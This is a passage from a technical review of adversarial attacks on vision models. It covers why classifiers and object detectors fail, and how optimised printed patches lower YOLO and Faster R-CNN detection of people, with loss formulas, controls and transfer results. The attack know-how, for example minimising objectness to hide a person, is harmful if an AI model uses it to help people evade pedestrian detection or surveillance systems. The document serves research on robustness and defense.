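| Altered, same wrong class each time | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with consistent wrong labels is stronger evidence, despite its lower scores, because a network that learned only the visible shapes from it would call every dog a cat and score below chance. The new network must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in real photographs of cats. With random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features that leaked into the alterations, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

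In this theory, the misleading evidence comes from statistics the classifier learned in training. The alteration adds a cue that really does accompany cats, and the classifier uses it as it learned to. The theory also explains why a pattern optimised against one model can fool another, which is called transfer. Models trained on similar data will find similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled pictures, and the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original network.

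A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set from features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), but their classifier got only 2.0% of strongly altered images right, compared with 61.6% for one trained adversarially. They conclude that the supposedly robust training set still contains fragile features.

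Crawford and colleagues also show that fragile features can't account for every adversarial image. Some exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, which they call bugs. To identify these, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. An alteration that also changes the copies' answers probably uses features of the data, while one that has little effect on the copies probably exploits a bug.

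On CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks exploited bugs, while most of the stronger ones used features of the data. Small changes to the image usually undid the attacks that exploited bugs. Crawford and colleagues took images designed to fool one network but not its copies, and applied the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network then classified about 86% of them correctly, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time after the same changes.

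The image of a printed pattern changes in similar ways when its wearer turns or the light shifts, so a pattern that keeps working in front of a real camera is more likely to exploit learned features than a bug. This is an inference from small classifiers, and someone optimising a pattern can also select for bugs that survive such changes.

### Features that share dimensions

The fragile-feature theory describes what a network learns from its data but not how the network stores it. Each layer holds a list of m numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that store more than m features in a layer, which is called superposition. Some of the directions must then overlap, so activating one feature changes the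 measured value of another.

If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all the other features

The second part is interference. If three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, the product vⱼ · vᵢ is −0.5 for every pair. Suppose the features are "person", "foliage" and "stripes". When the image contains only a person, at strength 1, the reading for "person" is 1. If foliage and stripes also appear at strength 1, the person is still fully visible, but each added feature subtracts 0.5 from the "person" reading, which falls to zero.

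This overlap does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once, and networks can learn to suppress small amounts of interference. But an adversary can activate many overlapping features together, which produces a different kind of misleading evidence. In this example, foliage counts against a person only because of where the network stored it, and it need not have been rarer around people in the training photographs.

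Experiments on toy networks support the mechanism. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, because rarely active features encourage superposition. Attacks of a fixed relative size did more damage to networks that stored more features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. However, networks were temporarily less vulnerable when their features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

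In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a classification task in which each class had its own group of input values and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. They could recompute the correct answer after every attack, so they counted only answers that were wrong for the changed input. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes. When the two numbers were equal, the class directions ended up at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

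The attacks also closely matched the direction that Stevinson and colleagues had calculated from the weights, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the best attack on a linear network follows from the weights whether or not features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula for the best attack does not itself establish superposition as the cause.

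The transfer results bear more directly on the statistical explanation. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to occur together in the training data, then tested whether attacks made for one network also worked on another. With independent inputs, 5% of the attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when classes occurred in pairs and 98% when a single cycle linked all the classes. Correlations in the data had led separately trained networks to arrange their features more similarly. So even if interference causes the wrong answer, the learned statistics can determine which features interfere.

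### Main cause or one cause among several

The evidence is less clear in networks that classify photographs, where nobody knows the full list of features. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images.

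They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and take seriously the possibility that it is the main one. But they could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to test whether its robustness changed. Something about adversarial training other than its effect on superposition could also make a layer easier to rebuild.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition and found that it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread across them. Adversarial training raised this number to as much as double in networks trained to distinguish two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, and in some deep layers of ResNet-18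 on CIFAR-10 the number rose to as much as four times its original level.

The two results may be compatible. Bereska and colleagues expect fewer features when the task is hard for the size of the network, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder than CIFAR-10. Even so, a network that becomes more robust while storing more features is hard to explain if superposition is the main cause.

Stevinson and colleagues argue more modestly that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, image classifiers built on attention layers. For each attack, they measured how the altered pixels changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with the overlap between class directions. An attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car", for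 example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

With ten classes, the overlaps predicted these side effects well when the network had only two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). A network with two dimensions is also a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy against 89%. Strong weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, so the effect doesn't depend on that artificial design.

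However, Shi and colleagues note that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. If overlap between class directions were the main weakness, robustness should have risen as the overlap fell. Features in earlier layers might still have interfered with one another, but the main experiments did not measure those.

A toy experiment links superposition to fragile features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained networks with 20 dimensions on 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stood in for fragile features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 features at two levels.

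The design made this outcome likely because the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, and the attack could change an image by roughly five times the greatest strength of a faint feature, or more. In addition, the task was to reconstruct the inputs, so none of the features predicted a label. Elimadi's result shows how adversarial training could reduce superposition by removing fragile features, but real fragile features may not be as easy to separate.

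Researchers also disagree about how common superposition is. Stevinson and colleagues call it the norm in widely deployed networks, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its presence in large language models as an unproven hypothesis. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether deep networks in general are vulnerable only when this mechanism operates, and how often it does. The experiments so far support Stevinson and colleagues' claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable better than they support the claim that it is the main cause of vulnerability.

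### From invisible changes to a visible patch

Nearly all of this work used image classifiers and small changes spread across the whole image. None of the experiments above tested a detector on a person carrying a printed pattern, so applying their results to that case is an inference.

The arithmetic of aligned changes partly applies to patches, which cover few pixels but can change each one a lot. A 60 × 60 pixel patch covers 10,800 of the 1,228,800 values in the image, less than 1%. If it changes each by half the brightness range, the changes add up to 5,400, slightly more than the 4,819 from changing every value in the image by one level. With weights of the same average size, the patch would have at least as much effect as the invisible change. But a network is much less likely to behave linearly over changes that large, so the objection from piecewise linearity is stronger for patches.

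The theory of fragile features extends more easily to patches, because whether a feature counts as fragile depends on which changes the adversary may make. If the adversary may replace part of the picture with any printable pattern, features that withstand invisible changes can count as fragile, and these might include textures and shapes that people can see. An adversary with a patch can therefore exploit more features than one restricted to invisible changes.

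Researchers could repeat the mislabelling experiment for detectors. They would add patches to empty street scenes until a detector reports people there, label those places "person", and train a new detector on the altered scenes. If the new detector then found real pedestrians, the patches must have contained features that real pedestrians share.

Superposition is harder to apply to detectors. A classifier with 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions must overlap some class directions, but COCO has only 80 classes, so a detector trained on it wouldn't have to overlap their directions in a layer with at least 80 dimensions. The detector's internal features might still overlap, since there could be far more of them than classes.

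Most classifiers must choose some class, so an adversary has to make a wrong class score highest. A detector can report no object, so lowering one score may be enough. But several candidate boxes usually fit the same person, and the pattern has to push all of their scores below the threshold.

### Predictions for patterns on people

Perhaps the simplest explanation for why a patch makes a detector fail is that the patch is unlike anything in its training data. If unfamiliarity alone were enough, random patterns should work as well as optimised ones of the same size in the same place.

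Classifier experiments give little reason to expect low confidence on unfamiliar images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit in 98% of them, with an average confidence of 93%. After training on such noise, another network learned to reject all of it, but a small adjustment to the noise still fooled it. A detector trained on a lot of background may likewise ignore a random pattern and still respond to an optimised one.

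An image doesn't seem to need to be unfamiliar for a model to fail on it, either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have also found adversarial examples within the range of realistic images. It raises this as an objection to some theories in which models behave well on realistic images and fail outside that range because they have no examples there.

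If a patch works only by hiding cues, a grey rectangle should work as well as any pattern, and a pattern held beside the person should have no effect. The laboratory tests use a random-noise control that covers the same part of the body as the optimised patch, so any difference in their effects must come from their content.

If the patch adds misleading evidence from features that many models learn, it should transfer to other models, especially those trained on similar data. It may also resemble another class, because showing the detector a different object is one way to make "person" less likely. One patch in the laboratory tests resembles a teddy bear. This should work best when the class scores must add up to a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others. When each class is scored independently, a teddy bear lowers the "person" score only if the detector has learned to treat its features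 as evidence against a person. A patch that relies on interference could mix unrelated features and not resemble any object.

Transfer between models doesn't help us choose among the three theories, because all of them predict it. Goodfellow and colleagues expect it because models trained on the same task learn similar weights, Ilyas and colleagues because they learn similar fragile features, and Stevinson and colleagues because similar data lead to similar arrangements of features. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the patch may exploit either a bug in one model's weights or a real learned feature that the other model stores differently.

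## Laboratory tests of patterns placed on a person

In 2019, Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from the detector YOLOv2 with a printed square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body. They knew of no earlier attempt with people. Previous attacks had targeted objects such as stop signs, which all share one shape and colour scheme, but a pattern for people has to work across different clothes, builds and poses.

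Many newer versions of YOLO have followed YOLOv2, so the success rates are now only of historical interest. The experiment's design is still instructive because it compared different optimisation targets and included a control pattern.

### The 2019 experiment

The patch starts as random pixels, which software pastes onto people in photographs. Backpropagation then adjusts the pixels, while the detector's weights stay frozen, to lower a loss with three terms:

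L = α × L_nps + β × L_tv + L_obj

L_nps is the non-printability score. It measures how far the colour of each pixel lies from the nearest colour that a printer can produce, and adds up these distances. L_tv is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If p(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j, that pixel contributes

√[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

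A plain square scores zero, while almost every pixel in a checkerboard of single black and white pixels contributes √2. The term therefore favours smooth blotches over fine speckle. α and β weight these two terms.

Only L_obj, the highest objectness score of any candidate box in the image, depends on the detector. YOLOv2 makes five predictions at each point of a grid 32 times coarser than the image, so an image of 416 × 416 pixels has 845 candidates. Minimising the highest score gradually lowers the scores of all the boxes that fit a person, because once the top box's score falls below another's, the minimisation targets that other box.

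Thys and colleagues also tried two variants of this term, minimising either the class score for "person" or the product of that score and objectness.

Thys and colleagues tested their patches on photographs from the INRIA Person Dataset. They used YOLOv2's own detections on the same photographs without a patch as the reference boxes, so recall without a patch was 100% by construction, and people YOLOv2 had already missed did not count. Recall in this test is the share of the original detections that remain at a confidence threshold of 0.4. Thys and colleagues describe it as the share of a surveillance system's alarms that the patch fails to prevent.

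| Pattern on the person | Recall (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 | 94.02 |
| Class score minimised | 77.58 | 82.08 |
| Both scores minimised | 39.31 | 42.8 |
| Objectness minimised | 26.46 | 25.53 |

The pattern that lowered objectness alone worked best, and the pattern that lowered only the class score did little better than noise. Part of the reason may be that YOLO models don't learn class scores for empty regions. The highest "person" score in an image may therefore come from a region that the detector would never report, and much of the optimisation could go into lowering scores that don't affect detection.

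In most of the failures that Thys and colleagues looked at, the patch was off-centre on the person, although it had always been centred during optimisation.

### Unfamiliar patterns and covered bodies

Random noise hid 13% of people, while the best optimised pattern, at the same size and in the same place, hid 74%. Noise is at least as unlike an ordinary photograph as the optimised patterns are, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the effect. If noise hid people only by covering the torso, then covering accounts for a little over a sixth of the best pattern's effect.

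Noise is an imperfect control, though. When a detailed patch fills only a small part of an image, each image pixel averages many patch pixels. Averaging 25 independent noise pixels cuts the contrast to a fifth, so the detector may receive something close to a grey square, while a smooth pattern with large shapes keeps its contrast. The comparison therefore does not show whether any bold pattern would work as well as an optimised one.

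In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) retested the 2019 patch on the 288 INRIA test images, and also tested noise, a plain blue square and several new patterns. They used five detectors trained on COCO, including two versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, VGG16 and ResNet-50. The table gives AP for "person" in per cent.

| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
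|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 87.0 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Random noise | 76.9 | 86.0 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 83.4 |
| Plain blue | 76.9 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 87.7 | 85.9 |
| 2019 patch (made for YOLOv2) | 12.6 | 70.1 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 74.2 |
| Made for YOLOv3 | 66.0 | 32.9 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Made for Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 75.6 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 51.0 | 78.2 |
| Made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 13.2 | 29.2 | 44.1 | 60.9 | 72.0 |

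Noise and plain blue have similar effects, lowering scores by 1 to 7 points, which suggests that both act mainly by covering the body. Patterns made for a single detector are a better control than either. The one made for Faster R-CNN lowers that detector's score by 40 points but YOLOv2's by only 5, about the same as noise (4). The one made for YOLOv3 lowers that detector's score by 54 points but lowers the score of the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN by 5. Each pattern is equally bold in both tests, and all the detectors were trained on the same photographs. If a pattern worked merely because it was bold or unlike the training data, it should have harmed both detectors.

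*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also controls for colour. It optimises patterns of flat-coloured cells in one of several palettes and compares them with reference patterns in the same palette. Across a range of YOLO models, AP averaged about 0.37 lower with the optimised patterns than with the references. Because the palettes were the same, the difference must come from how the cells are shaped and arranged.

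These controls make missing evidence an unlikely main cause. Most of the effect comes from the pattern's content, as we would expect if the pattern adds misleading evidence. But the failures to transfer also count against a simple version of the statistical explanation. If a pattern worked only by showing a cue that every detector learns from COCO photographs to count against a person, it should work on every detector trained on COCO. The effect evidently also depends on how a detector uses its training data, including how its layers combine and store what they learn.

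### The patch that became a teddy bear

When Thys and colleagues minimised the product of the two scores, one of the patches came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. They had not targeted the "teddy bear" class, but it is one of the COCO classes, and YOLOv2's class scores add up to one, so a higher score for "teddy bear" meant a lower score for "person".

The bear pattern is also evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause. Bears are familiar to a detector trained on COCO, yet the version of the loss that produced the pattern hid 61% of people, almost five times as many as noise did.

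Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer poorly to models trained on datasets without a "teddy bear" class, such as PASCAL VOC. A detector trained on PASCAL VOC has no "teddy bear" score to compete with "person", and may never have learned features that distinguish a toy bear from other things. Thys and colleagues gave the expected poor transfer as another reason to minimise objectness, which produced patterns less tied to one class. They didn't report testing the prediction, and most later transfer tests can't show whether it is right because they use detectors trained on COCO, which includes the class.

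Tan and colleagues found that detectors labelled several of their patterns as objects. They optimised one pattern for YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, and YOLOv2 labelled it "teddy bear". YOLOv3 labelled another pattern "apple", and Faster R-CNN labelled a third "potted plant". When they added the patterns, the number of candidate boxes for "person" fell sharply, while the numbers for some other classes rose, even though their loss had targeted only the "person" scores.

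In these cases the detector still reports a box, but with the wrong class. Lower objectness removes the box altogether.

### Why the toaster patch failed

A patch that fools an image classifier may not fool an object detector. In 2017, researchers at Google published a patch that made classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else was in it. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) added this patch to a photograph of several objects, and the detector Faster R-CNN still detected all of them correctly.

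They attribute this to the number of targets. A classifier assigns one label to the whole image, so a patch with very strong toaster features can determine that label from anywhere in the frame. Faster R-CNN produces about 20,000 candidate regions, and the patch lies outside most of them. It can create strong evidence for a toaster in its own region without removing the evidence for a dog in another. A simpler obstacle may also have been that the detector in this demonstration had no toaster score for the patch to raise. The detectors in their main experiments had the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, which don't include a toaster.

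Liu and colleagues then optimised a patch against the detector's box positions and classes together. One version, which the detector was meant to report as an object, reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1 to 0.98 and that of YOLO from 65.7 to 1.85, even when placed in a corner of the image away from the objects. The version without a target class also reduced mAP almost to zero, although the reported figures are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give an mAP of zero for both detectors in their text, but 2.9 for Faster R-CNN in their table, and the individual class scores for YOLO average about 3.4.

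These patches also transferred almost perfectly between detectors. A patch made for YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72, and one made for Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to 0.02. In most later tests of patterns on people, transfer between the two has been much weaker.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) repeats the toaster result with newer detectors. Patches made for image classification lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 through YOLOv11 on COCO by only 3.0 to 4.4 points. When natural image noise was also present, mAP fell by 16 to 21 points. The comparison has no figures for the noise alone, so we can't tell how much the patches contributed.

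### Newer detectors

The most effective objective of 2019 relied on the objectness score, which some current models, such as YOLOv10, don't have. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, therefore targeted YOLOv10's scores for "person" directly. Their control was a set of plain squares in 11 shades of grey. Each square's side was half the shorter side of the person's box, so the square covered 10% of a box 2.5 times as tall as it is wide.

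The grey squares lowered AP on COCO from 0.59 to 0.52. In Bayer and colleagues' simplest experiment, optimised patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most, though these figures include copies of the detector that had trained on earlier patches. The effect on a person carrying a patch is probably larger, because the software put patches on only about half the people. They also caution that other settings could have produced stronger patches. YOLOv10 is therefore vulnerable even though it has no objectness score, but these figures don't show how vulnerable it is.

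The original 2019 patch was much less effective against the newer detectors tested in *AdvSerial* than against YOLOv2. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) rendered it and other patterns on the clothes of computer-generated pedestrians, filmed from above by a virtual camera. YOLOv2 missed 13% to 17% of the figures with white, grey and noise patterns, and 53% with the 2019 patch. The smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 missed only 3% to 8% with the 2019 patch. With Huang and colleagues' own pattern, also optimised on YOLOv2, YOLOv8 missed 36% and YOLOv10 missed 33%, but YOLOv12 missed only 8%.

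Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, seem to contradict this. In their comparison on INRIA, the 2019 method reduced the mAP of YOLOv8 to 16.2 and that of YOLOv9 to 15.8, from 100 without a patch. This is probably because they used the method to make a new patch for each detector. Their own method's figures in that comparison match those for patches tested on the detector they were made for. If so, the old pattern works poorly on newer detectors, but the 2019 method can still produce patches that fool them.

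Their own patches lowered mAP to below 45 for every pairing of eight detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. They report no results for noise or a plain pattern, so some of the drop may come from covering the body. The table's labels contradict the text about which detector is the target, so the direction of transfer is unclear. The text's version is more plausible, because under the table's labels a YOLOv2 patch would be more effective against almost every other detector than against YOLOv2.

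### Outside the training photographs

Most of these tests use INRIA, where people are large and usually stand upright. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tried patterns from many earlier studies on COCO and seven sets of driving images. They treated each detector's boxes on the clean images as correct, so mAP without a patch is 100. Random patches lowered it to between 80 and 88 on eight older detectors. The 2019 patch lowered it to between 72 and 86, never more than 10 points further than a random patch. On YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, the difference was only 5 points, compared with 64 in Tan and colleagues' test on INRIA.

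Size probably explains much of the difference. If a detector shrinks an image from 1,600 pixels wide to 640, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide shrinks to 16, and a patch half as wide as the pedestrian shrinks to 8. Little of a detailed pattern can remain at that size, so the patch may affect the detector much as a plain square would.

Cao and colleagues also argue that mAP exaggerates the success of patches. A patch may break one good box into several small ones, or leave only one box around the head and shoulders. If none of these boxes overlaps the reference box by at least half, mAP counts the person as missed, even though a car might still brake for a box around someone's head. Cao and colleagues therefore count an image as a successful attack only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box at all.

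The table gives the percentage of such images, averaged over the eight datasets. T-SEA is an earlier method designed for transfer, and P³A is the paper's own method. All the patterns except the random patch were made for YOLOv2.

| Detector | Random | 2019 patch | T-SEA | P³A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 67.2 | 71.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 31.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1 | 25.2 | 31.7 | 35.7 |
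| SSD | 18.2 | 22.2 | 35.2 | 49.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1 | 31.6 | 26.0 | 47.5 |

The choice of measure can change the conclusion about how strong an attack is. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowers mAP to 53, compared with 83 for a random patch. But the detector completely misses a person in 26% of images with T-SEA, compared with 23% with a random patch.

Although this measure is strict about each person, it counts an image if the detector misses even one person in it. If an image contains ten people and each has an independent 2% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 18%. This may be why the random patches score so high, and it makes them an essential comparison.

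P³A patches made for YOLOv2 also caused YOLOv8 to miss a person in 38% of images, RT-DETRv2 (a transformer detector) in 42%, and YOLO11 in 45%. Cao and colleagues don't report how often random patches caused misses with these three detectors. If that rate was about the same as with the older detectors, the optimised patches roughly doubled it.

### Which detectors resisted

No detector design has resisted patches in every study. Tan and colleagues found that the 2019 patch hurt Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone the least, lowering its score by about 9 points more than noise did. Thys and colleagues had also reported poor transfer to Faster R-CNN. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of eight detectors, Faster R-CNN kept the highest mAP under most of the methods, even against patches made for it.

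Huang and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN are harder to use. In one test, their YOLOv2 pattern made the detector miss 79% of the figures. In their transfer experiment, patterns made for YOLO models made it miss between 4% and 30%. Both tests appear to cover the same pairing of pattern and detector, so at least one of the results needs an explanation.

Detectors rank differently when the attacker can query them. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) introduces an attack that adjusts the patch using the scores the target returns, without access to its weights. It suppressed detections of people and other objects in 90% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 78% on YOLOv5 and 59% on YOLOS, a transformer detector. Faster R-CNN's resistance to patterns made for other detectors therefore seems to reflect its differences from the YOLO models more than general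 robustness.

The evidence on transformers is also mixed. YOLOS resisted the patterns best in that study, but RT-DETRv2 did slightly worse than YOLOv8 in Cao and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues found that patterns made for Deformable DETR, another transformer detector, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patterns made for YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR between 16% and 62% of the time. They suggest that patterns exploit features specific to a family of detectors. The results only partly fit this explanation, because a pattern that relied entirely on features specific to Deformable DETR should not have worked so well on YOLO models.

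YOLOv12, which resisted every YOLOv2 pattern that Huang and colleagues tried, also uses attention layers. But they tested only its smallest version and did not vary the attention layers separately, so the cause of its resistance is unknown.

### Limits of digital tests

Nearly all the transfer tests above changed the detector's design but kept its training data. Bayer and colleagues, for instance, tried their patches on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, all trained on COCO. An attacker facing a commercial camera or car would usually know neither the design nor the data, so the transfer rates may overstate how often an attack would succeed. They also don't show how much of the transfer comes from shared photographs and how much from shared architecture. Researchers could separate the two by training one design on two datasets with no images in common, then testing whether patterns made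 for one copy fool the other.

The pasted pattern is also unusually easy to see. Software can vary its brightness and angle, but usually puts it at a chosen point on the body, facing the camera, with nothing in front of it. Pasting can also create new visual cues. In the study of Voronoi patterns, people wearing the reference patterns became easier to detect when the researchers cut the people out and put them in front of new backgrounds, probably because the cut left a strong border around the body.

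Most digital tests score each image separately, but a camera records many views of the same person. A pattern that hides someone in half of all images might hide them in every other frame, or hide them for several seconds and then stop working. An alarm or braking system would respond very differently in these two cases.

Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed version of their patch. They reported that it generally worked well and that holding it in the right position mattered, but they did not count how often the detector missed the person.

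## Experiments that change the scene, the pose or the texture

The laboratory tests had to use noise and grey squares to separate the effect of what a pattern adds to the image from the effect of what it covers. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the detector an object in an unusual scene, from an unusual angle or with an unusual surface. If detectors rely on learned correlations between these features and the object's class, each change should cause misses, even when people still recognise the object easily.

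Several of the best-known experiments on pose and texture used classifiers, so their results may not carry over to detectors.

### A patch that touches nobody

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested whether a patch can fool YOLOv2 without covering its target, using photographs from PASCAL VOC. They pasted a 100 × 100 pixel patch into the top-left corner of each 416 × 416 image, covering just under 6% of it, and used only images in which the patch overlapped no object of the target class.

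Liu and colleagues had already reduced mAP almost to zero with a corner patch. But mAP also falls when a detector reports false objects at the patch, even if it still finds every real one. Saha and colleagues therefore ignored false detections that overlapped the patch. They also optimised the patch only to lower the target's class score where target objects stood. In their first test, they made a separate patch for every image.

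| Top-left corner | mAP |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.0 |
| White square | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
| Out-of-context patch | 75.9 |
| Optimised patch | 55.4 |

The white square shows that detection didn't depend on the part of the scene in the corner, so the optimised patch can't have worked by hiding evidence. The noise shows that an unfamiliar square isn't enough to cause the failure. The patch must have added misleading evidence that affected detections elsewhere in the image.

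The second test used one patch per class, optimised on half the images and tested on the other half. AP fell from 75.4 to 65.2 for people, from 79.5 to 60.3 for cars and from 84.8 to 59.2 for motorbikes. It fell most for aeroplanes, from 79.3 to 29.7, and hardly at all for dining tables. Aeroplanes may be vulnerable because they usually appear against the sky, but AP also fell by 36 points for cats, which have no such typical background.

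Saha and colleagues counted every box that scored above 0.005, so an operator with a higher threshold might see larger losses than these.

The patch also had to be large to have much effect. At 75 × 75 pixels, about 3% of the image, it lowered AP for people by only 0.3 points. A poster across the street would usually fill less than 3% of a car camera's image.

On KITTI, a set of driving images, the 100-pixel patches lowered AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The detector was trained on PASCAL VOC rather than driving scenes, which may have made its detections easier to disrupt. All these patches were added digitally.

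A patch optimised against objectness lowered mAP to 58.5, about as much as the patch optimised against class scores did. Thys and colleagues had little success targeting the class score, perhaps because their loss, unlike the loss in this experiment, also included empty regions.

### Training a detector to ignore its surroundings

Saha and colleagues suspected that the patch worked because YOLOv2 uses context. To test this, they retrained the detector in several ways to vary how much context it could use, and made new patches for each version.

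For out-of-context training, they cut objects from some training photographs and pasted them into others, so that an object's surroundings predicted its class less reliably. For the context penalty, they measured how much each part of an intermediate layer influenced a detection. If βᵢⱼ is the share of that influence at position (i, j), and all the shares add up to 1, the extra term in the loss is

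L = −(the sum of βᵢⱼ over positions inside the object's box)

This term is lowest when all the influence comes from inside the box. A third version replaced the filters in the later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which can't combine neighbouring positions, so each prediction depended on a smaller part of the image.

The other versions are comparisons. One penalised the detector's sensitivity to the input pixels, and two trained on images with adversarial patches made in either 30 or 2,000 optimisation steps.

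| Version | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Drop | Drop in AP for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| Out-of-context training | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Context penalty | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| 1 × 1 filters | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Pixel-level penalty | 65.8 | 49.0 | 16.8 | 11.9 |
| Patch training, 30 steps | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
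| Patch training, 2,000 steps | 64.0 | 41.6 | 22.5 | 12.0 |

This is causal evidence, because the researchers directly changed the detector's use of context and the patch's effect changed with it. Lower accuracy on clean images doesn't explain the smaller drops. Out-of-context training and the pixel-level penalty gave almost the same mAP on clean images, but the patch did three times as much damage to the detector trained with the penalty.

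The result for 1 × 1 filters was almost inevitable, since a patch can't affect a prediction that doesn't depend on that part of the image. It confirms how the patch acts but is weak evidence about what the detector had learned. Out-of-context training is more informative because it kept the network's design and changed only the training images. It reduced the drop from 20.6 points to 5.3, which suggests that most of the vulnerability came from correlations in the training data.

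Alternatively, the detector may have learned to disregard insertions, because every out-of-context image contained something foreign. Training on images with real patches should also have taught it to do this, but that training didn't reduce the drop. This counts against the explanation, though the patches used in training may have been too weak or too few.

The defenses lowered mAP on clean images by 11.2 points with out-of-context training and 17.3 with 1 × 1 filters, but by only 0.8 with the context penalty. The ordinary detector under attack still had a slightly higher AP for people (65.2) than the one with out-of-context training (64.3).

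Saha and colleagues also tested a separate classifier trained to spot the patches, which recognised 98.3% of the attacked images. When they optimised new patches to fool both the classifier and YOLOv2, the classifier's accuracy fell to 5.5%, while YOLOv2's mAP stayed low at 57.7. Blurring the images raised mAP under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but patches optimised with the blur in place lowered it again to 53.3.

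The first patches were thus easy to tell from ordinary photographs, but whatever distinguished them contributed little to their effect on YOLOv2. This is further evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause, but it is limited because the new patches may look just as strange and merely evade this one classifier. Saha and colleagues expect that a newly trained classifier could detect them.

### Ordinary objects in the wrong place

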